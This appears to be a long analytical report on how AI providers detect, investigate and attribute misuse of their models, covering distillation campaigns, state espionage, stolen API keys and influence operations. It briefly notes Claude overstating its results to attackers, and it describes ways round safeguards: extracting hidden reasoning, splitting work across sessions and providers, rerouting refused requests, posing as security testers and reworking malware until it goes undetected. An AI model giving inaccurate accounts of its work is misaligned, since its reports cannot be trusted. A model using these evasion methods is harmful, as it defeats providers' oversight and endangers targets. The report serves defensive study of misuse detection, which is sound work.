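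Anthropic used different evidence to identify each company. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as if a program were dividing the work among them. Moonshot's accounts were more varied, but metadata in their requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic traced MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Other companies had seen some of the same operators on their own services.

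The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba was much larger. In a June 10 letter, described in a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The operators inserted the same prompt into every request to make Claude write out its reasoning between tags before answering. Such a prompt is useful for producing training data, and it is also easy to search for.

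Anthropic gives less detail about how it tied the campaign to Alibaba. It says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts in proxy networks, then tries to attribute the traffic to an organisation. But some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi, so knowing that a request came from that pool is not enough to identify who was behind it.

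OpenAI disclosed its own case on September 30 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators wanted the model's reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from users. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had the model write it out as plain text in another. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit the same extraction pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users.

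Average use per account varied enormously between the campaigns:

| Activity | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, total disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba-linked operators, peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 a day |
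| Moonshot, one ten-day period | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 a day |

At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, the average account sent a request about every 100 seconds, day and night. That rate is odd for a person but not for a software agent. In the OpenAI case, a limit on each user's volume would have been useless, because two matching prompts a day would look normal on any account. The accounts had the extraction pattern in common.

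Johnson reports that OpenAI first spotted low-level activity on July 1, but OpenAI's phrase "earliest observed activity" could also mean that it found this date later in its logs. If the campaign used the API, the 30 days of logs that OpenAI keeps by default would have gone back to June 28 on the day of the disruption. A search one week later would have missed the first few days of activity.

Moonshot's activity was even harder to recognise from its content, because the requests came from real customers with real work to do. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic also found that another Chinese company, Zhipu, was collecting answers from a different American company's model and using Claude mainly to grade them.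 Anthropic could see only the grading in its logs, which is why the American agencies want providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see.

### What the accused companies replied

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that the state-run Global Times had no answer from it either. They quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and said that distillation was a widely used technique. Anthropic later accused SenseTime too, in its September report. Johnson asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's claims, but the article included no reply.

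The Chinese government has answered more directly, rejecting American claims in July that Moonshot had used Anthropic's technology and insisting that China's AI sector had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has said American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law.

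Some independent researchers also doubted the July claims, complaining that the evidence was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI has not helped its case. It gave no technical grounds for linking the campaign's "core cluster" to Moonshot, told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons, and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. But the American agencies back much of Anthropic's account. Their advisory names six companies, five of which are among the seven in Anthropic's September report.

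The best-supported claim is that the accounts were coordinated, and a provider needs little more than that to ban them, especially if they also used false identities or stolen cards. Naming the company behind them takes more evidence, and outsiders can't check the metadata Anthropic relies on. Account records alone can't show whether the copied answers made a particular model better.

### The privacy cost

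A classifier that scores a message and then discards it reveals little about the person who wrote it. The methods in this section, however, work only if the provider keeps information from past conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, so a system that looks for a few offenders over months could also build profiles of everyone else.

In its monitoring before the 2024 American elections, for example, Anthropic used Claude to select a sample of conversations about American politics and voting, then ran Clio on them. Staff reviewed the clusters and, in a limited number of cases, the conversations themselves. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which is lawful but broke the company's rules.

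The providers' main answer is to restrict who can see the data. Sumers and colleagues say that Anthropic applies the same access rules to summaries as to the original conversations. OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access to user information and work in secure systems under confidentiality requirements. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio stores summaries instead of full conversations where it can, and does not support analysis by location. They also argue that automated summaries spare users from having people read their chats in bulk.

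Clio has good privacy results when Anthropic uses it for research. Anthropic discards clusters that come from too few accounts, and a model removes any cluster whose summary contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private data remained in the final clusters. But when Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it leaves out both steps and lets authorised staff trace the results back to individual accounts, since it would be hard to ban anyone otherwise. Users can therefore learn little from the audit about the version that might lead to a ban. Even the research version has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from its output.

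Investigations can also reach people who never chose the provider. The Moonshot customers whose requests ended up with Claude thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic believes one of them was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. That customer had uploaded surveillance data about a single person, who had even less say in whether Anthropic received it, and Anthropic described the material in its public report.

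How long a provider keeps data matters, as does who can see it. Anthropic can keep a classifier's score for five years after deleting the flagged text, so the score could count against a user when nobody can reread the conversation to check whether the classifier was right.

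## How misuse goes unnoticed for months and is then discovered

Detection lag depends largely on how often an offender does something that looks suspicious, and on how many suspicious requests it takes before somebody opens the account. If an account sends n requests a day, a classifier flags a share p of them, and staff review an account after k flags, then on average:

days until review = k ÷ (n × p)

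A classifier can work as designed and still take months to lead staff to an offender. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a careful attacker sends 20 requests a day, the classifier flags one in 1,000, and staff review an account after three flags. They will review this account after 150 days on average. If the attacker spreads the same work over ten accounts, each account will take an average of 1,500 days to reach review, although the first of the ten will probably get there much sooner. If the attacker instead automates the work and sends 2,000 requests a day from one account, staff will review it after a day and a half on average.

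The formula also assumes that the provider can read the requests, that the account holder sends them, and that the whole job goes through one provider. At least one of these assumptions is false in many of the published cases.

### Why the signs are missing

Sometimes a provider has no stored text to review when it investigates misuse. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. Investigators found that such requests normally went through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content. But its developers had also used Claude for their own work through accounts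 outside that service, where they discussed customers who disliked having their requests blocked. Anthropic does not say how long the platform had been running when it was discovered.

Some offenders divide a job among several AI services, so that no provider sees all of it. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 real ones during two weeks in April 2026. Another company's model suggested replies for people the studio had hired to make the apps look genuine, and an image model made the profile pictures. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed that customers were paying to talk to people who did not exist.

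The security company Deepwatch describes a similar split in attacks on American government bodies. The intruders used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run commands, so Anthropic would have seen the commands without the reasoning behind them.

Other misuse goes unnoticed because each request is harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences, for their government's benefit. About 61% of their activity was building web pages and 26% was general programming. This was the work their employers paid for, so those requests would have contained nothing for a classifier to flag.

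A group of Russian freelancers who wrote software for attack drones had a similar advantage. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work. The accounts dated from late 2025 and early 2026, before the drone project started in mid-May. A system that weighs suspicious conversations against normal ones would therefore have had many normal ones to count.

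A threshold can also be too high for a particular model or kind of user. Anthropic has described a researcher who spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude, exchanging thousands of messages. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, but the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, older or smaller models that had looser safeguards because Anthropic thought they could offer little dangerous help. Anthropic later judged that the help had been mostly clerical. It has not described a case that went undetected because its score fell just short of a threshold.

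Two other researchers redesigned toxins with little interference because Anthropic had built its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic eventually banned them for connecting from unsupported countries. Their work may have been entirely medical. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* quotes an interview in which Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called such cases "incredibly nuanced".

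Finally, a system may raise a flag that nobody follows up. Anthropic has published no clear example, though a company would be reluctant to do so. The closest case involves a weapons cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but let others through because the cell hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. The cell went on to test-fire a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why. Anthropic does not say when it first blocked a request or how long the accounts stayed open afterwards.

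One reason a block may lead to no further action is the time it takes to review refusals. Anthropic's newer classifiers would produce 50,000 refusals in 100 million exchanges, and reading them at ten minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours.

### A Russian espionage group

The most serious espionage case in Anthropic's September report involves a group the company calls GTG-20006 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people it has caught abusing AI). Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, as Martin notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026).

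The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software for a drone's vision system, which it spent several days reverse-engineering. It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used that access to reach guests' phones and laptops, with a particular interest in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Altogether, it used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

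The group automated much of this work, including maintaining its malware. AI agents checked whether security products detected the malware. If a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, and then the group redeployed it. People stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions.

Victims sometimes learn of a break-in from an antivirus alert. If the attacker can respond to every alert with a new version of the malware, outsiders may take longer to notice the attack. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", do this faster than defenders can issue new detections. The same loop should be fairly conspicuous to the AI provider, because few customers repeatedly ask a model to change a program until antivirus software stops recognising it, although hired security testers sometimes do.

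According to some press summaries, the rebuilding loop ran for 130 days, but that figure is not in Anthropic's report. Anthropic does not say when the group started using Claude, or when and how its investigators noticed the group. It says only that it stopped the activities in the report between December 2025 and August 2026. Microsoft published an analysis of the hotel attacks in July 2026, but Anthropic does not say whether that helped it find the group. The case therefore shows that a state-linked group got a great deal of work out of Claude before Anthropic stopped it, but not whether this took weeks or months.

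### Three weeks on a stolen key

Anthropic describes a case involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. The affiliates worked separately, with their own tools, but followed much the same routine. They collected passwords and access keys that companies had left exposed, used them to break in, and went straight for customer databases. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left in the code.

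During several break-ins, the affiliates also found keys to AI services. They used one of the keys for roughly three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service, continued attacking a non-profit organisation they had already breached, and worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards that was disguised as a French police website.

A stolen key gives attackers free computing and lets them pass as its owner. If the owner is a software company, some code about logins and databases is normal, and the key may have years of honest use behind it. The owner might notice a larger bill, but Anthropic does not say whether that happened here or who discovered the theft.

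Three weeks is a long time for attackers who work this quickly. In one attack, they went from a single stolen developer token, a kind of access pass, to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a provider that reviewed every flag the next morning would have been too late. Another affiliate used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

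In one of their largest thefts, the affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic does not say that the affiliates used the stolen key for their largest thefts, so these cannot all be counted as harm done during the three weeks.

Other attackers have made key theft part of their routine. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month in spring 2026 attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys so that its requests blended in with those of the real owners. The hacktivist had 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them, taking, among other things, about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

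### How cases come to light

Automatic flags start some investigations, as with the chikungunya grant. The classifier had already blocked every exchange connected with the request, and Anthropic could have stopped there. Its staff investigated further because of the subject and the military institute, and only then found the platform.

Staff also search for misuse without waiting for a specific flag, which can turn up work that no classifier was built to catch. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

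Anthropic says it found five of the nine influence operations in the September report through its own investigations, two through "internal detections" and two through tips. The first two categories are hard to tell apart from outside, since an investigation may begin with a flag. Anthropic does not say how it found the cyber operations, where a few hours can make a great difference.

One of the tips came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and concerned a radio station in the Central African Republic that Wagner had founded and paid for. A Russian speaker was using Claude to write the station's pro-Russian material, most of which looked like the work of a local journalist. The project's researchers knew who was behind the station, which Anthropic could not have learned from the scripts alone. The other tip came from OpenAI, which had seen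 banned users return to its service. It led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics in batches of 50.

Press reports can have the same effect. In the North Korean case, Anthropic found many accounts through recent public reporting, then more by exchanging private intelligence with partners. This outside information was especially useful because the operatives' requests looked so much like other users'.

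Victims and police seem to play a smaller part in discovering misuse than they do in ordinary crime. None of the cases in the September report clearly began with either. Someone who loses money to a phishing email can't tell which model, if any, wrote it. The police may learn more once they have a suspect's name or computer, but by then the harm has usually happened. OpenAI, for instance, found a second account belonging to the attacker in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada only after the attack.

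### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The institute's website listed scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia.

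OpenAI traced the posts to a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic hint of their origin. They posted the results on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. One operator also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at readers in Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' activity.

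OpenAI's models didn't write the articles on the institute's website, so OpenAI could not have found most of the operation in its own logs, and investigators had to read the site. They checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another page referred to Germany's former "traffic-light" government as the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. The site also listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute.

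In response to a Le Monde article based on OpenAI's findings, the institute said it "strongly rejects" the accusations, according to The Jerusalem Post. Anyone can check the copied articles, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for where the accounts came from. The link between the articles and the accounts is less certain. OpenAI acknowledges that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, and it cannot determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

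The website dates from February 2025, and OpenAI had apparently examined it by July 17, 2026, about 17 months later. It is unclear how long the misuse went undetected, because OpenAI doesn't say when the operators started using ChatGPT. The harm seems to have been small. Most posts drew few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The website was still online when Fortune (2026) reported on the bans, because OpenAI can close only accounts on its own services.

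### What the published dates show

The table below adds three cases. In the first, a criminal used Claude Code in the summer of 2025 to steal data and demand ransoms, sometimes of more than $500,000. Anthropic responded by developing a new classifier and another detection method, which suggests that its existing ones had not been enough. The second is the suspected state espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. In the third, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce articles and spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of September 28, 2025.

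| Case | Start | Discovery | Lag | Route of discovery | Harm done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion with Claude Code | Unpublished | By August 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Possibly 17 or more organisations attacked in one month |
| Suspected state espionage campaign | Unpublished | Mid-September 2025 | Unpublished | Anthropic's own detection | Break-ins and data theft |
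| Former Sputnik Moldova editor | Before September 28, 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished; at least nine weeks to the ban | Internal detections | False claims before an election |
| GTG-20006 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | More than 20 organisations targeted; hundreds of gigabytes of data extracted |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, one stolen key | Unpublished | Unpublished | About three weeks of use | Unpublished | A retail chain breached; other attacks continued |
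| Hacktivist on stolen keys | Spring 2026 | Unpublished | About a month of use | Unpublished | At least 14 organisations breached |
| Russian drone software | Mid-May 2026 | By August 2026 | At most three and a half months | Internal investigation | Attack software written and partly tested on hardware |
| International Burke Institute | Unpublished; website from February 2025 | By July 17, 2026 | Unpublished | Investigation of social media posts | Small audiences on several platforms |

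No row in the table has firm dates for both the start and the discovery. Some lags are limits worked out from other dates. For example, Anthropic's September report covers only activity it stopped from December 2025 onwards, so at least nine weeks must have passed between the Moldovan election and the editor's ban. Unusually, the distillation campaign against OpenAI has dates for both its first observed activity and its disruption, which were 27 days apart.

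Even with two dates, it can be unclear what a company noticed at the time. Anthropic dates the first signs of one fake-news network to September 11, 2025, when several of its sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes. If staff saw this as it happened, they took at least eleven weeks to ban the account. If they worked out the date afterwards, the network went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, meaning before the sites had found a real audience, but by then they had published at least 8,913 articles.

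Readers can't infer a typical lag from the table, because it leaves out misuse that nobody has found. Suppose 100 operations begin in January, and providers discover half of them after one month and the other half after twelve. A threat report published in July would contain 50 cases, each with a lag of one month, although the average for all 100 is six and a half months. Operations that providers never discover would not appear in any report.

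The companies also choose which discoveries to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and Martin points out that the company gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers many more cases, with 832 accounts banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. But Anthropic picked those accounts because it knew enough about what they had done, so the sample probably favours long investigations and users who said a lot.

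Some offenders describe their misuse in their own files. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives no start date for its two groups of accounts and does not explain how they were discovered, but one group had uploaded a report on its own strategy, including how to set up social media accounts that would escape detection. A propagandist in Bangladesh ran an operation with a program called "fake_news_3.py" while rotating through 29 Claude accounts.

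## Investigating a flagged account

A flag usually comes with a score, a category and a few lines of text. Few offenders leave evidence as obvious as a file called "fake_news_3.py". The investigator has to decide how soon to open the account, how much of it to read, and how sure to be before acting. Delay gives a real attacker more time, but a hasty investigation can cut off someone who has done nothing wrong.

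### Which account to open first

Reviewers need to triage flagged accounts by how much harm could follow and how soon. If they took flags in order of arrival, an ongoing break-in could wait behind hundreds of cases of students cheating. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a score that Anthropic developed to show which users deserve the most attention. The score ranges from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three components: the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

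Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. That works badly when investigators know nothing about one factor. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a user scores 0.9 for threat, 0.8 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying these scores gives 0 and ranks a user with working malware last, whereas adding them gives 1.7 out of 3. However, Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the sum does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

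The score was applied to accounts that Anthropic had already banned. A live queue would also need some measure of urgency. A thief emptying a mailbox should come before a weapons proposal that needs years of laboratory work, even if the proposal scores higher.

### Who may read the conversations

A reviewer has to read beyond the flagged passage, because the surrounding text can make it look more or less harmful. Some business customers can see when Anthropic's staff read that text.

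According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, staff may view a customer's content only for a reason on a short published list, such as a safety investigation. Each view creates a record that the customer can see within two business days, which names the department but not the employee. The system covers API traffic, including Claude Code when it runs on an API key, but not consumer plans such as the free app. It doesn't change what staff are allowed to read.

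This openness is a problem when the customer is the suspect, because the customer may learn from the record that someone is investigating. Investigators would then have at most two business days before the customer could find out.

Some arrangements allow almost no human review. Under one of OpenAI's, formerly called Eyes Off, the company keeps encrypted logs, but no person reviews them unless the law requires it. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards send alerts to the customer, and the customer decides who reviews them. Willing (2026) notes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that this matters to firms whose own rules limit who may see unpublished information or customer records.

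### Ten days in September 2025

The best-documented investigation concerns the suspected Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers built a framework that broke each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to Claude Code. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September. Its report gives no start date, but Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The attackers may have used Claude before that, while they were preparing. One of Anthropic's detection systems triggered an immediate human investigation. These systems include classifiers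 and YARA rules, which search for known patterns of text or code.

Mapping the campaign took another ten days. Investigators found many accounts running separate instances of Claude on different parts of the attacks. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them instead of waiting to find the whole network. An immediate ban stops one account's attacks, but it also warns the operators, who may move to accounts investigators haven't found. Waiting would have let investigators watch the rest of the network, but the break-ins would have continued. Banning accounts immediately was probably the better choice because government agencies and large companies were under attack.

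Investigators also have to check whether an account has more than one user, so that they don't mistake several people's activity for one person's. In a later case, Anthropic examined an account used to write a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had written the application in about an hour.

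In the espionage case, investigators counted roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude had overstated its results to the attackers, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so investigators had to check any successful theft recorded in its output.

Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" during the same ten days, but has not published the dates or the number notified. An early warning lets an organisation search its own systems, which the provider can't do. But if the warning rests on something Claude made up, the organisation's security staff will spend days looking for a break-in that never happened.

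Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data. The report does not explain how they checked its work, which would be worth knowing given what Claude had told the attackers.

Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, partly from the pace of the requests. The accounts also sent Claude far more data than it wrote back, which suggested that it was sorting stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person. Anthropic first announced a peak of "thousands of requests per second", which was at least a hundred times too high, and corrected it the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

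### Keeping the evidence

Investigators need to save the relevant text before the provider deletes it on its normal schedule. If an investigation begins two weeks after the first attack and lasts ten days, investigators will need requests up to 24 days old, which leaves little margin when the provider keeps logs for 30 days.

Anthropic can preserve particular content for longer, for example when a safety review confirms severe harm, though it says it rarely does this. A reviewer or an automated system can start the process. Some business customers hold the encryption keys to their own data, so Anthropic re-encrypts the preserved text with a key the customer doesn't control. This prevents a customer under investigation from making the evidence unreadable by withdrawing its key. The customer still receives a record that Anthropic has kept something.

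Saving text early makes sense because staff can delete it later but can't recover it once it is gone. However, an account may contain years of private conversation, most of it irrelevant, which is a reason to save less. Saving selected messages is a reasonable compromise, provided investigators also keep those that support an innocent explanation.

### Judging work that could be legitimate

The chikungunya grant that Anthropic's classifier blocked in May 2026 was harder to judge than the espionage campaign, because nobody had attacked anyone and the applicants were working scientists. Anthropic considered the research, the institution behind it and how the request had reached Claude.

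The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The aim was to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can help researchers develop vaccines and treatments, and chikungunya has no licensed treatment, but it can also make the virus more dangerous. Because the disease already circulates naturally, a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak.

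The military institute added to the concern, even though civilian researchers were apparently going to run the project. A military link is a reason to investigate further, but armies also study infectious diseases to protect their soldiers.

The hidden route through American servers doesn't by itself show harmful intent, because any scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to conceal their location to use Claude. Investigators also found that the platform's developers had built a way to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. This shows that the developers wanted to get around the safeguards, but researchers annoyed by an overcautious classifier might want the same thing.

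Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names because identifying them could put them at risk. It could act without determining the scientists' intent because the platform had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions.

An investigator who correctly judges a researcher's intentions might still not know what the research is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons. Most of these scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research. By contrast, someone who openly tells a chatbot about a plan to hurt people is probably not very sophisticated.

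The operator regained access within days, and the later activity gave investigators more evidence. Claude had helped edit the project's research outputs, so Anthropic inferred that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. Those documents emphasised functions the altered virus had lost rather than ones it had gained. This emphasis could reflect the experiments accurately or be meant to make them sound safer, and outsiders can't tell which without the documents.

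Investigators had more time to be careful here than in the espionage case, because the classifier had already blocked the exchanges and many steps remain between a grant application and an altered virus.

### Working out who is responsible

A provider can ban an account without knowing who owns it, as with the distillation campaigns. In one weapons case, Anthropic banned a user who was designing an anti-torpedo system, apparently for the Chinese navy, but said it could not attribute the work to a specific person or organisation. Attribution matters more when the provider wants to warn likely targets, inform a government or accuse someone publicly.

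Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the 2025 espionage campaign, but did not give a probability. In testimony, Graham cited technical evidence from the network the attackers used to hide their connections, and said their targets matched known Chinese interests. The attackers also kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays.

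Jacob Klein of Anthropic gave a similar account in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that he could not disclose all the evidence. The overlap is probably the strongest part of the case, but outsiders can't examine it. Working hours are easier to fake, and on their own they fit anyone in the same time zone. Several independent clues that support the same attribution are more convincing than one, although a careful impostor could fake more than one.

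Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have built something privately. She suggested they might have wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham suggested, more simply, that they chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent.

Other critics focused on how little anyone outside Anthropic could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders search for in their own systems. He also said existing tools could detect the techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those organisations, but not a smaller company that may also have been a target.

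Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said it remained unclear which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to step in. Klein acknowledged that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. He estimated that without AI the campaign would have needed a team of about ten.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack reported that when the case alarmed a US senator, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being played by people seeking "regulatory capture". Anthropic does have a policy interest, since Graham used the same testimony to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. That is a good reason to want independent confirmation of the attribution, but it doesn't show that the attribution is wrong.

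### Why skill is a weaker clue

Investigators used to treat skill as a clue to identity. A long campaign that used custom tools against many organisations suggested a government, because few others could employ enough specialists. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind a campaign. It has seen a lone hacktivist, several criminals and the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 all sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

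Its study of 832 banned accounts points in a similar direction, although it measured the danger users posed, not their identity. Anthropic banned the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Guru and colleagues left out other accounts banned for cyber misuse when there was too little detail to identify the techniques involved.

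The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in each summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into broad tactics, such as gaining entry, and more specific techniques. They counted 13,873 observed actions, about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The count excludes anything the summaries omitted.

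The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The espionage group received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more than 30. The group stood out because it had built software to make Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another.

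A better warning sign was lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one part of a network to others. Only 54 of the 832 users had Claude help with this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of that gap may come from the method, because Anthropic's scoring system rates techniques as well as users.

### What the 832 accounts can't measure

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that AI-assisted attackers are becoming more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

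Better detection could in principle explain the whole increase. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk offenders are active in each half of the year. In the first half, the provider catches 20% of each group, which is 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk offenders, so higher-risk offenders make up 33% of those caught. It then improves its tools for finding higher-risk offenders and catches 50% of them in the second half, while still catching 20% of the low-risk group. It now catches 250 higher-risk and 200 low-risk offenders, so the higher-risk share rises to 56% even though the mix of active offenders is the same.

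Guru and colleagues have some evidence of a real change. Attempts to identify accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%, which suggests that more users were getting help after breaking in. But better detection of activity inside networks could also produce that pattern. The median number of techniques per user stayed at 16, and the most common techniques changed little.

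The study also concludes that more attackers are using AI. That may well be true, but this sample can't establish it, because the researchers chose accounts based on how much detail was available. To calculate a rate of misuse, they would need the total number of accounts and the number of offenders among them, including those Anthropic never caught.

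## Cutting off access, from one account to a whole feature

Once investigators have confirmed banned use, the provider has to decide how much access to take away. The options range from withholding a single answer to switching off a model that millions of people use. Broader measures also stop unidentified offenders, but they affect more people who have done nothing wrong.

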